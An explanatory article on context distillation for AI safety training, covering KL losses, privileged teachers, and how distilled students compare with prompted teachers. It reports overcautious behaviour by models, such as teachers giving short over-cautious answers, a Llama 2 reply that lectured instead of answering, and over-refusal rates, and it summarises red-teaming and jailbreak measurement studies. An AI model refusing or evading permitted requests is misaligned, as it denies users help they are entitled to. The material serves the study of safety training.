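# Can a model trained to imitate a prompted version of itself become safer than that version?

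## What does it mean to train a model on a prompted version of itself?

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a prompt as it already behaves with one. A developer places an instruction before every conversation, such as one to refuse requests for help with a crime, and the model's answers become safer. The developer then records those answers and trains the same model to give them without the instruction. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) introduced the technique, and by 2026 several research groups were using versions of it for safety training. The prompted model is called the teacher and the model in training is called the student, although both begin as the same network. Whether the student can become safer than its teacher, or can only inherit the teacher's behavior, including its errors, depends on what the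 training rewards and on what "safer" means.

### Prompts and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the process repeats. A model can therefore respond differently to the same request, for example by refusing it 99 times and complying the hundredth.

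A system prompt is text that the developer puts before the user's message. It does not change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It changes the next-token probabilities only because the model computes them from text that includes the prompt, so removing the prompt removes the effect.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In the classical form, the student is a small network and the teacher a large one. In context distillation, the two start with identical parameters and differ only in the input each is given (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022, *Learning by Distilling Context*).

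Training needs a number for how far the student still is from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the tokens v, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log [P(v) / Q(v)],

which is zero only when P and Q are equal. It also depends on the order. Forward KL puts the teacher first, and reverse KL puts the student first.

Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and the reply must start with one of three tokens: "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or "Sure". The figures below are invented and use natural logarithms.

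| | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with the prompt | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Student before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Student with one stock refusal | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

The student is unsafe before training, since it opens with "Sure" 40% of the time. The student with the stock refusal declines exactly as often as the teacher. Forward KL still places it more than three times as far from the teacher as the untrained student is, because it almost never uses "Unfortunately", which the teacher uses about half the time. Reverse KL instead places the untrained student farther away. Its largest penalty is for "Sure", which has a probability of 1% under the teacher and 40% under the untrained student.

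Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, state that forward KL penalizes a student for giving too little probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalizes it for favoring outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. *E²-OPSD* (2026) notes that either penalty grows without limit at the extremes. A student that never opens with "Sure" but otherwise keeps the teacher's relative probabilities is safer than the teacher, yet its reverse KL is 0.01 and its forward KL is infinite. Both numbers measure resemblance to the teacher, so they reflect safety only to the extent that the teacher behaves safely.

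### The training procedure

In its simplest form the procedure has four steps.

1. Put the prompt in the model's context and run the model on a large number of inputs.
2. Record what it writes, or the probabilities it gives to each next token.
3. Remove the prompt.
4. Adjust the parameters until the model's outputs on the bare inputs come close to the record.

Askell and colleagues wrote the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

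L(θ) = KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) ).

Here p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt, X is a piece of text, and p_θ is the student with parameters θ. The prompt appears only on the left side. In their version, X came from a large existing body of text.

Context distillation aims to make a model behave as if a prompt were in its context, which is different from training the model directly on the prompt's text. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its context predicts 64 next, while a model trained on the list learns that texts tend to look like the list and does not predict that a new text will begin with 64.

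Snell and colleagues turned this into a general method with four parts that the developer supplies: a source of raw inputs, a template that wraps each input for the teacher, a shorter template for the student, and an "answer extractor" that can remove the teacher's working and keep the final answer. The teacher is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed throughout training. In other versions, the developer updates the teacher from the student during training. Snell and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, because training only on the sampled words would throw away information. They approximated each distribution with 100 samples because the vocabulary has between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

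On ten language tasks, a teacher whose prompt included a task description and worked examples scored 43.4 on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. The student saw only the input. Distillation raised its score from 9.0 to 34.7, recovering about three quarters of what the prompt added. Snell and colleagues describe the teacher's score as "generally an upper-bound" on the student's.

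Two of their other results fit that description less well. In eight-digit addition, the teacher wrote out its steps and reached 93% accuracy, while the student, trained only on the final answers, went from 0% to 95% without writing any steps. The two-point lead is too small to show much. The other result came from a database-query task whose eight worked examples did not all fit into the context, so the researchers gave the teacher a random four each time. A model with four examples in its context scored 14.2% before this training and 16.2% after it. No single prompted teacher had seen all the examples the student learned from, and Snell and colleagues name this case as the exception to their upper bound.

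### Who writes the training text

Developers also choose whose text the training uses. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on answers the teacher writes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the student first answers an input without the prompt. The teacher, with the prompt in its context, then computes its own probabilities at every position in that answer. The loss is the average reverse KL over those positions, and it is used to update the student's parameters. The argument for this method is that a student trained only on the teacher's text never encounters its own mistakes during training. It may learn to continue a refusal without learning to break off an answer that has started to comply.

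When the teacher marks a student's long answer, its corrections to the later parts are unreliable. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an unsafe student begin an answer and the teacher finish it. The longer the student's part was, the less often the teacher brought the answer back to safety.

Many papers pair on-policy text with reverse KL and off-policy text with forward KL, but these are separate choices. Piskorz and colleagues varied them independently while distilling a larger model into a smaller one on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text (on-policy) and 73% with the teacher's (off-policy). The direction of the KL mattered more. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every setting with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. On-policy text did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task.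 The result is a reason not to assume that on-policy text is better, but it is limited evidence about safety training, because none of the tasks concerned safety and the teacher was a different model rather than a prompted version of the student.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small direct comparison of how the divergences affect safety, using the same 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on-policy with each. With forward KL, the model averaged 11.8% harmful answers and 10.3% refusals of harmless requests. With an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, it averaged 15.4% and 6.4%. Reverse KL alone fell between them on both measures.

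### Why developers do it

A prompt takes up part of the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once, and adds cost and delay to every request. The student model trained by Snell and colleagues needed 11.1 times fewer tokens than its teacher on the ten language tasks. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) describes a related technique for reducing this overhead, which compresses a whole prompt into one trained token.

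The other reason, which bears more directly on safety, is that a prompt works only while it is present, and anyone who runs a model from published weights can leave it out. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, tested Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model of that year with and without a prompt. Without one, the model complied with even the most unsafe requests in their set, but it complied with fewer when given Mistral's recommended safety prompt. Distillation trains such behavior into the model's parameters, so leaving out the prompt does not remove it.

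### Four systems to compare

Röttger and colleagues tested a deployable prompt, meaning a fixed safety prompt that doesn't refer to any particular request and that a company can use with real customers. Many recent teachers have something stronger, a privileged context, which includes labels that don't exist when a stranger types a question into a live service. Fu and colleagues sort their training requests into harmful and harmless beforehand. Before each harmful request, they tell the teacher: "This prompt contains a harmful request. Your only allowed action is to refuse." Before each harmless one, they tell it to answer helpfully and without disclaimers. The teacher in *StepSafe* (2026) receives an annotated verdict and the relevant evidence.

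| System | Safety text in its context | Usable with real users |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | Yes |
| Prompted model | A deployable prompt | Yes |
| Privileged teacher | A note about this particular request | No |
| Student | None | Yes |

"Safer than the teacher" can mean safer than the model with a deployable prompt (the second row) or safer than the privileged teacher (the third). A developer can use the first comparison to decide whether to distill or simply keep the prompt. The second compares the student with a system that already has the answer. According to *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a student that cannot see the privileged text can in general only match the teacher's average over the texts it might have received. A student can easily beat the deployable prompt without matching the privileged teacher, in which case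 it has benefited from better supervision than a fixed prompt provides but has not surpassed its teacher. When the teacher's prompt is itself deployable, as in the original 2021 work, the two comparisons are the same.

Showing whether the student is safer than its prompted teacher requires scores for both, but published results do not always include the teacher's. Ye and colleagues report results for the original model, the prompted teacher and the distilled student. In their main results, Fu and colleagues compare the student with the original model and with students trained by other methods, but do not include the teacher's scores.

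### Measuring safety

The most common measure is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful in drawing out undesirable behavior. An attack can be a plain harmful request or a jailbreak, which is a request rewritten to get past the model's training. The judge can be a person, another model, or a program that searches for set phrases. Some papers instead report the defense rate, the fraction of attacks that fail.

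The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged harmful requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when answers were checked only for refusal expressions, and 50% of the time when a language model assessed them. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each validly measures its own quantity. Comparing a student with its teacher therefore requires the same requests, attacks, number of attempts and judge for both.

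An average can also hide a weakness. If one of 100 rewordings of a harmful request works, the average success rate is only 1%, but anyone who tries them all gets the harmful answer. A worst-case measure counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. Fu and colleagues report both measures for 159 harmful behaviors combined with human-written jailbreak templates. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the average attack success rate was 1.4% after off-policy training and 0.7% after on-policy training. But at least one template worked for 90.6% of the behaviors in the off-policy model and 61.6% in the on-policy model. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar effect across settings of a single attack. The best setting's success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points below the share of requests that at least one tested setting broke. The worst-case rate is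 usually more informative because a real attacker can retry, but it rises with the number of attempts, so it is of little use for comparing two systems unless both face the same number.

All of these measures count only harmful responses, so a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, both on average and in the worst case. Röttger and colleagues call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Their test therefore includes 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, alongside 200 unsafe ones. A model's over-refusal rate is the share of safe requests that it refuses, wholly or in part. The Mistral safety prompt raised this rate from under 2% to about 19%.

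Distillation can produce the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a written set of safety principles and found that the teacher's answers became short and over-cautious. The student's score on one safety benchmark rose from 69% to 99%. On another test, a judge compared the student's answers with the original model's, and the student's win rate for helpfulness fell from 50 (parity) to 25.

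Combining harmful answers and over-refusal into one score does not fully solve the problem. Fu and colleagues average five percentages, three for harmful answers and two for over-refusal, and subtract the result from 100. A model that refused everything would score 60, slightly above the 59.78 their smallest model scored before any safety training.

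## Does imitation make the teacher a ceiling?

With perfect training, the teacher is a ceiling on the student's safety. The KL divergence is zero only when two distributions are equal, so a student that reaches zero loss on every request gives each possible answer, including the harmful ones, exactly as often as the teacher does. If the prompted teacher complies with 3% of harmful requests, the student also complies with 3% of them.

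A student that imitates its teacher almost perfectly can be only slightly safer than the teacher. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the probabilities that two distributions give to any event differ by at most √(KL/2). If the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's whole answers averages 0.0002, their rates of harmful answers differ by at most one percentage point. The same bound prevents the student from becoming much less safe. But it covers only the requests on which the fit is close, and training enforces the fit only on the training requests, so the student can differ from the teacher by any amount on other requests.

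### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a developer tests two teachers on 100 harmful requests. Teacher A refuses each request with probability 0.9. Teacher B always refuses 90 of them and always answers the other 10. Both have an average defense rate of 90%, but their students can end up with different rates.

| What the developer does | Student of A | Student of B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the teacher exactly | 90% | 90% |
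| Always takes the likeliest answer | 100% | 90% |
| Trains only on safe samples | 100% | 90%, plus any of the ten that generalization covers |

Exact imitation preserves each teacher's pattern of failures as well as its average failure rate. The pattern matters when an attacker can retry. If the attacker tries each of the 100 requests ten times, A's student gives at least one harmful answer to about 65 of them, and B's student to only ten.

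Teacher A's errors are random. Its most common response to every request is refusal, so always choosing the most likely response removes all of these errors. Teacher B's errors are systematic, because its most common response to the ten requests is harmful.

The same difference matters for output filtering, which keeps only the safe samples for training. If the developer samples five answers to each request, at least one of A's is almost always safe. None of B's answers to its ten requests are safe, so those requests drop out of the training data. The student may still learn to refuse them because they resemble the other 90, but the data does not guarantee it. To be sure of correcting B's errors, the developer needs information that B's answers do not contain, such as safe answers from another source.

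The entry of 100% for A requires that refusals not be split among many wordings. In the earlier example with three opening tokens, the untrained student refused 60% of the time, but its most likely token was still "Sure", at 40%, because the refusals were split between two other tokens. A fair comparison would also take the most likely answer from the prompted teacher, and A would then refuse everything without any distillation.

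Experiments in mathematics show a similar divide. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave a teacher the worked solution to each problem and trained a student that did not see the solutions. After training, the student answered correctly more often on problems within its reach, but it remained unreliable on problems that the original model had never solved in screening.

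The form of the loss may contribute to this. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that under reverse KL, the update to a token is proportional to the student's current probability for it. If a student refuses a request with probability 0.001 and its teacher refuses with probability 0.99, the gradient on the student's refusal logit is about 0.01 under reverse KL and 0.99 under forward KL. A student trained with reverse KL can therefore be very slow to learn a refusal, even when the teacher is right to refuse.

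### The privileged imitation gap

In principle, a student can completely absorb a deployable prompt, because the prompt is the same for every request. A privileged context changes from one request to the next, so even a student with unlimited capacity and training faces a further limit.

Let z stand for what the student has in its context, namely the request and the answer so far. Let R be the hidden note, which can vary even when z is the same, and let q(a | z, R) be the teacher's probability for the next token a. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* proves that the student distribution with the lowest expected forward KL is the average

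p*(a | z) = E[ q(a | z, R) | z ],

taken over the notes that are compatible with z. The proof needs only one step. Write q̄ for this average and split the logarithm of q/p into the logarithm of q/q̄ plus the logarithm of q̄/p. Averaging over the notes then gives

E[KL(q ‖ p)] = E[KL(q ‖ q̄)] + KL(q̄ ‖ p).

The first term on the right does not contain p, so training cannot reduce it. It equals the mutual information between the next token and the note, which measures how much the teacher's choice depends on text the student lacks. The second term is zero exactly when the student matches the average. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) derive the same split in *PAST* and add that a student with less capacity has the same target but approximates it less well.

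Suppose 30% of the people who ask how to open a locked car without the key are thieves and 70% are owners, and the teacher can see from a note which is which. The teacher refuses 99% of the thieves and 1% of the owners. The student receives identical text from both groups, so it must treat them alike.

| | Thieves who get an answer | Owners who get a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the note | 1% | 1% |
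| Best student under forward KL | 70% | 30% |
| Best student under reverse KL | 86% | 14% |

The reverse-KL student's optimum is a geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, as *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* points out, rather than the ordinary average. In this example, that favors the more common case. If 70% of the senders were thieves, reverse KL would raise the student's refusals from 14% to 86%. The mix of harmful and harmless requests in the training set can therefore determine how a student handles the ambiguous ones.

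The gap disappears when the request itself reveals the note's instruction. A request for a working bomb design is harmful whoever sends it, so every compatible note gives the same instruction and the average equals the teacher. *Overcoming Scaling Limits* makes this point about mathematics, where each problem has one fixed solution that a capable enough student could work out. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies the intermediate case, where the learner can identify the hidden context from what happens during an episode. The paper proves that on-policy methods handle such problems better because they train the learner to recover from its poor early actions, while off-policy methods can leave it repeating them.

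For safety training, this suggests that notes labeling requests as harmful or harmless do little damage in obvious cases. The gap should be largest where the danger depends on facts outside the text. A single fixed safety prompt is the same for every request, so there is nothing to average over. Consistent with this, *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* reports that training on a fixed system prompt transferred its behavior with no loss of accuracy, while training on hints specific to each mathematics problem failed.

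### Students that end up below their teachers

A student that learns the average of its teacher's actions can do worse than a student with no teacher. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), Weihs, Jain and colleagues proved an earlier version of the averaging result and illustrated it with a game of doors. In the four-door version, one door opens with an unknown code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the good door changes at random each round. An expert who knows which door is good always gets 2. A student that imitates this expert without knowing the good door learns to open the three doors equally often, for an average reward of −0.67 per round. It could have gotten 1 by learning the code, but the expert never uses the coded door, so imitation doesn't teach the student to use it.

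Similarly, a clarifying question is often the best reply to an ambiguous request, but a teacher whose prompt already resolves the ambiguity has no reason to ask one. A student trained only to match that teacher would not learn to ask either.

Feng and colleagues construct a more extreme case. Their teacher solves a task by using a later part of the student's answer, which the student has not yet generated when it chooses each token. The teacher's choices cancel out when averaged, so exact distillation leaves the student unchanged. With ten-token answers, the teacher succeeds 100% of the time and the student 0.2%. The example is artificial, but it proves that a teacher's success rate alone does not guarantee anything about the student's.

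Real models have also got worse under this kind of training. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Each learned to imitate a copy of itself that had the full solution in its context. All five students scored lower on competition mathematics than before training, and the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. The teachers kept a high success rate while writing much shorter answers, but the students learned to write shorter answers more reliably than they learned to write correct ones.

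A control experiment points to the hint as the cause. Kaur and colleagues trained the same small model on a larger teacher that had no solution in its context, and the student's score rose to 39.2%. When they added the solution to the teacher's context, the student's score fell to 35.0%. *DAPD* (2026) reaches the same conclusion after finding that performance did not drop when the researchers gave both sides of the comparison the same information.

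It is less clear how the hint does its damage. Kaur and colleagues found that a hinted teacher lowers the probability of words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often precede a correction, and that the trained students used fewer of them. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested whether this explains the damage by removing or reducing the loss at such words. The students used them about as often as before, and accuracy did not improve. The students in these trials answered directly during training, so the results do not rule out the explanation for long reasoning.

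A student can also fall short of a teacher that has no hint. In on-policy training, the loss compares the student with the teacher's continuation of the student's text, and that continuation can be much worse than what the teacher would write alone. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* reports that a 14-billion-parameter teacher answered 62.1% of a set of science questions correctly on its own, but 46.0% when continuing a student's partial answer. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) tested five ways of adapting the student when distilling from partial answers that already contained an error. The student moved closer to the teacher, but its accuracy did not improve and often fell. The ceiling in on-policy training is therefore the teacher's behavior after the student's opening, and in safety training that opening may already be harmful.

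Armandpour and colleagues seem to report the opposite, since they found the teacher's corrections more useful on failed attempts than on successful ones. They measured how closely each correction matched the direction of the change that would most increase the student's chance of success, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For a 0.6-billion-parameter student on reading questions, the average was 0.044 on failed attempts and 0.011 on successful ones, both close to zero. The two findings can both be true because a failed attempt also includes everything written before the mistake.

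### Four assumptions behind the ceiling

The claim that a student can only equal its teacher rests on four assumptions:

- The student receives the same kind of input in use as in training.
- The student fits its target exactly.
- Training adds no information beyond the teacher's outputs.
- The teacher stays frozen.

If any of these conditions fails, the student can turn out better or worse than the teacher. Repeated training with an updated teacher breaks the last condition, because the target then changes with the student. Failures of the other three account for most cases where students have outperformed their teachers.

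The best-known older case, which involves added information, is *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018). Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained a network to classify images, then trained a second network of identical design to match the first one's outputs. The second network made fewer errors. Language models also improved, and the gains continued over several generations, though each added less than the one before. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small labeled photographs, the resulting networks had error rates of 3.5% and 15.5%, among the lowest at the time.

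These students trained on the correct labels as well as the teacher's outputs, so they could learn the right answer where the teacher was wrong. They also started from new random parameters, which gives a network a chance to make mistakes different from its teacher's. A student in context distillation usually has no labels and starts as a copy of its teacher, so the 2018 result does not show that imitation alone can remove a teacher's errors.

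Recent methods for mathematics add information by checking final answers. *Overcoming Scaling Limits* applied the distillation loss only to attempts that a checker had marked correct. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 0.1 points for ordinary training on all attempts. The teacher did not need a correct solution in its context; another of the student's attempts, usually one that had not passed the check, was enough. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), the check determines whether an update encourages or discourages an answer, and the hinted teacher affects only the size of the update at each token, so the student no longer has to match probabilities that depend on hidden text. Applying either approach to safety would require a way to judge whether answers are harmful that is as reliable as an answer key.

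A student can also improve on its teacher by fitting the teacher's outputs inexactly. Suppose the training labels contain a real pattern and some noise, both of size 1. A penalty on large parameters limits the teacher to 0.9 of the pattern and 0.5 of the noise. A student trained on the teacher's outputs under the same penalty learns 0.81 of the pattern and 0.25 of the noise. The squared error, counting both the missing pattern and the remaining noise, falls from 0.26 to 0.10. It falls to 0.09 in the third generation but rises to 0.12 in the fourth, because the pattern keeps shrinking too. The student improves because the penalty removes noise faster than the pattern. A systematic error as strong as the pattern would survive just as well as the pattern.

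This calculation concerns models trained from scratch with a particular penalty. Zhang and colleagues, citing 2021 work by Stanton and colleagues, note that for large networks in general, closer imitation does not always lead to better results on new data. An inequality from research on weak-to-strong training relates a student's gain to its misfit with the teacher, but it holds only under conditions that a badly chosen student can violate.

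A training loss that looks like imitation can move the student away from its teacher. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the plain forward KL with a common variant that caps each token's contribution. Under the plain loss, a 1.7-billion-parameter student moved closer to its teacher, which had been given hints, and its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. An 8-billion-parameter student trained with the capped loss moved away from its teacher, while its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

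The cap explains the change of direction. A token's loss exceeds the cap when the teacher gives that token noticeably more probability than the student does. The loss is then held constant, so it no longer pushes the token's probability up toward the teacher's. He and colleagues prove that the capped loss has the same gradient as ordinary imitation of a different target, in which the capped tokens keep only a share of the student's own probability. With their very low cap of 10⁻⁷, imitating that target moved the student away from the teacher and toward longer reasoning.

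A later loss deliberately moved the student away from the teacher, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 73.8%. It still reached 71.5% when the teacher's hints were solutions to unrelated problems. The students in these experiments improved on their own starting point by avoiding the teacher's short answers. In safety training, the teacher's distinctive behavior is usually refusal, so a loss that moves the student away from it could make the student less safe. Developers who use a capped loss can check for this by measuring the uncapped divergence during training.

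### Gains without a hint

If students learned mainly from the hidden solution, removing it from the teacher's context should remove most of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 5,319 mathematics problems, each with six hints that ranged from the bare answer to a complete record of someone's reasoning. They also trained a student whose teacher had no hint. During training, the student answered directly, and the teacher scored its answers in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering. The researchers then tested the student in thinking mode too.

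| Teacher's hint | Gain after 100 steps, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.7 |
| Correct answer only | 2.4 |
| Complete reasoning | 2.4 |
| Polished solution | 3.1 |

These gains are for a 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 80%. More than half of the best gain appeared without any hint. The polished solution added another 1.3 points, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having tested six hints.

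The teacher without a hint is the original model in thinking mode, and the student beat it in that mode by a small margin, without new information about the problems. This result depends on training and testing the student in different modes. The loss compared the student's direct answers with thinking-mode scores, but the test measured thinking mode, so the ceiling argument never applied to the student's performance there. The loss was also capped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training gave the student better access to abilities the model already had, since both modes use the same parameters. Their largest gains came on problems that the original model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time with thinking. The addition result of Snell and colleagues is similar, since their teacher wrote out its steps and the student learned to answer without them.

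Qiu and Agarwal varied the thinking mode separately for the teacher, the student in training and the final test. When all three were the same, training with a hinted teacher gave no lasting gain. The largest gains came when a thinking teacher trained a student that answered directly in both training and testing. At the end of training, students scored higher if their teacher had not been given the solution than if it had, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. The gains are measured against the original model's direct answers, so they show a student catching up with its teacher's thinking mode rather than passing it.

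The hints did help the teachers in that study solve problems. On 35 problems that the 8-billion-parameter model had failed in all 12 screening attempts, it solved 59% with the solution in its context and none without it. But even with the solution, it correctly flagged no more than about a quarter of the partial answers that contained an error. Distillation relies on the teacher's ability to judge answers it didn't write, which is a different task from producing a good answer.

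Hints still have some effect. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) points out that a worked solution changes the teacher's style and structure as well as supplying the answer, so even a wrong or unrelated solution can usefully change the training target. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026), teachers with correct and incorrect solutions produced similar students, while training directly on the incorrect solutions produced weaker students. But Zhang and colleagues found that replacing a relevant solution with an unrelated one of the same length lowered performance by about two points.

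Their gains also depended on the student writing direct answers during training. When they let it write long reasoning instead, the same teacher and hints produced losses in both model families they tested. This agrees with Kaur and colleagues, who found a decline in thinking models and found that a 4-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy when they switched thinking off during training.

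## Did the first models distilled from safety prompts match their teachers?

In the few comparisons published between 2021 and 2024, distilled models were usually about as safe as their prompted teachers. The exception was a multilingual model from 2024 that gave fewer than half as many harmful answers as its teacher, but that teacher was an earlier version of the model.

### Parity on fixed tests

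In 2021, Askell and colleagues distilled a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They put the prompt before ordinary training text and questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites, then ran a model with 52 billion parameters on the combined text. At each position they stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens. They then trained models of every size they had, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to match those probabilities, so only the largest model had a prompted copy of itself as its teacher.

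To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models continue 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and scored the continuations with an automatic detector. Among the plain models, which had neither the prompt nor distillation, larger ones wrote more toxic text. The prompt and distillation both lowered the scores, about equally in the larger models. The comparison with the plain models is not entirely fair, because they received only the opening, while the prompted and distilled models received it inside a request for a non-toxic completion. This doesn't affect the comparison between the prompted and distilled models, since both received the same wording.

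The prompt contained no refusals, yet it improved the models' scores on a harmlessness test, which measured how often a model favored the better of two answers to each of about 50 questions. The improvement suggests that, besides supplying examples to copy, the conversations in the prompt evoked a kind of assistant that the model had learned about from its training text and that also avoids causing harm. A student can therefore learn cautious behavior that nobody wrote into the prompt. But this generalization happens in the prompted teacher, so it does not show that a student can be safer than its teacher.

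The largest distilled models also did slightly better than the original models did without the prompt on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models would give more false answers. This comparison shows that distillation kept some of the prompt's benefit, but not how much.

Human raters talked to two models at once and chose the more helpful and honest answer at each turn. They slightly preferred the teacher, picking the prompted model over the distilled one about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence that distillation lost something. The 13-billion-parameter student learned from the 52-billion-parameter model, but it did no better against its own prompted version than the 52-billion-parameter student did against its own. Both students did about as well as models prompted with just one conversation. These results are limited evidence about safety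 because the raters were not asked to judge harm.

### Parity under attack

A year later, researchers at the same company, Anthropic, found that the prompt gave little protection against people trying to defeat it. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe 38,961 attacks by 324 paid workers who were red-teaming the models, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses. In each attack, a worker held a short conversation with a model and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the worker saw two replies and continued with the more harmful one. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and came in four types.

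| Type | Safety measure | Difficulty of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, apart from one example conversation to set the format | Baseline |
| Prompted | The 14 conversations from 2021 | About the same as plain |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies and a second model selects the two least harmful | Hardest overall |
| RLHF | Further training to earn high scores from the second model | Rises with model size |

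The second model is a preference model, which learns from human choices to score replies. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using those scores as a reward. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model scored as well for harmlessness as rejection sampling, while the prompted model scored slightly worse than the plain model. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, so small differences between the types of model mean little.

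These results conflict with the toxicity scores from 2021. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentence openings were less adversarial than a person who can adapt to each reply. Rejection sampling succeeded by choosing among 16 replies from the prompted model, so that model must often have been able to produce a safer one. Many of its failures were therefore random rather than systematic.

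The attacks probably tested the distilled student as well as its teacher. Ganguli and colleagues trained versions of the prompted models that no longer needed the prompt. They relied on the 2021 finding that the two behaved alike, and did not report separate results for the distilled versions. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who worked with the same family of models, write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the 52-billion-parameter distilled model "performs similarly" to the prompted one, and that their first 42,000 red-teaming comparisons all came from conversations with the distilled model. Ganguli and colleagues attribute the data for their preference model to attacks on the "prompted" model of that size, which suggests that many of those attacks were on the student. If so, the student matched its teacher, but neither was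 noticeably harder to attack than a plain model.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic then used context-distilled models as the starting point for RLHF. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports dropping this step because reinforcement learning brought a much larger improvement.

### Choosing which answers to distill

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 family of chat models, for safety in three stages, first on human-written safe answers, then with RLHF, and finally with context distillation. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) distilled short safety prompts, which they call "preprompts", using harmful requests as the training inputs. They generated preprompts from templates, using adjectives such as "responsible" and "wise".

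They also wrote more specific preprompts. Annotators had already sorted the requests into risk categories, so each category could have its own answer template. Under the template for criminal content, the model was supposed to address any immediate danger, refuse the request, mention legal alternatives and invite the user to ask for something lawful. The category label makes this a privileged context.

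A safety reward model, trained on human judgments of which answers were safer, scored the answers. A generic preprompt raised the scores, and a preprompt with an answer template raised them further. The scored answers were written with the preprompt in place, so the scores show that the teacher improved but not how closely the student matched it.

The preprompts also made some answers worse. One user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. The original answer traced the symbol to a cartoon by Thomas Nast. After context distillation, the answer objected to political stereotypes and never explained the elephant. Touvron and colleagues found that distillation on ordinary requests could cause more false refusals, so they limited it to adversarial requests. Even on those requests, answers that were already good tended to become vague because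 the model overemphasized the preprompt.

They therefore kept a distilled answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original answer. This preserved most of the benefit, since the largest gains came on requests that the model had handled badly. The student also did more than imitate its prompted teacher, because the reward model contributed human judgments that the preprompt did not contain.

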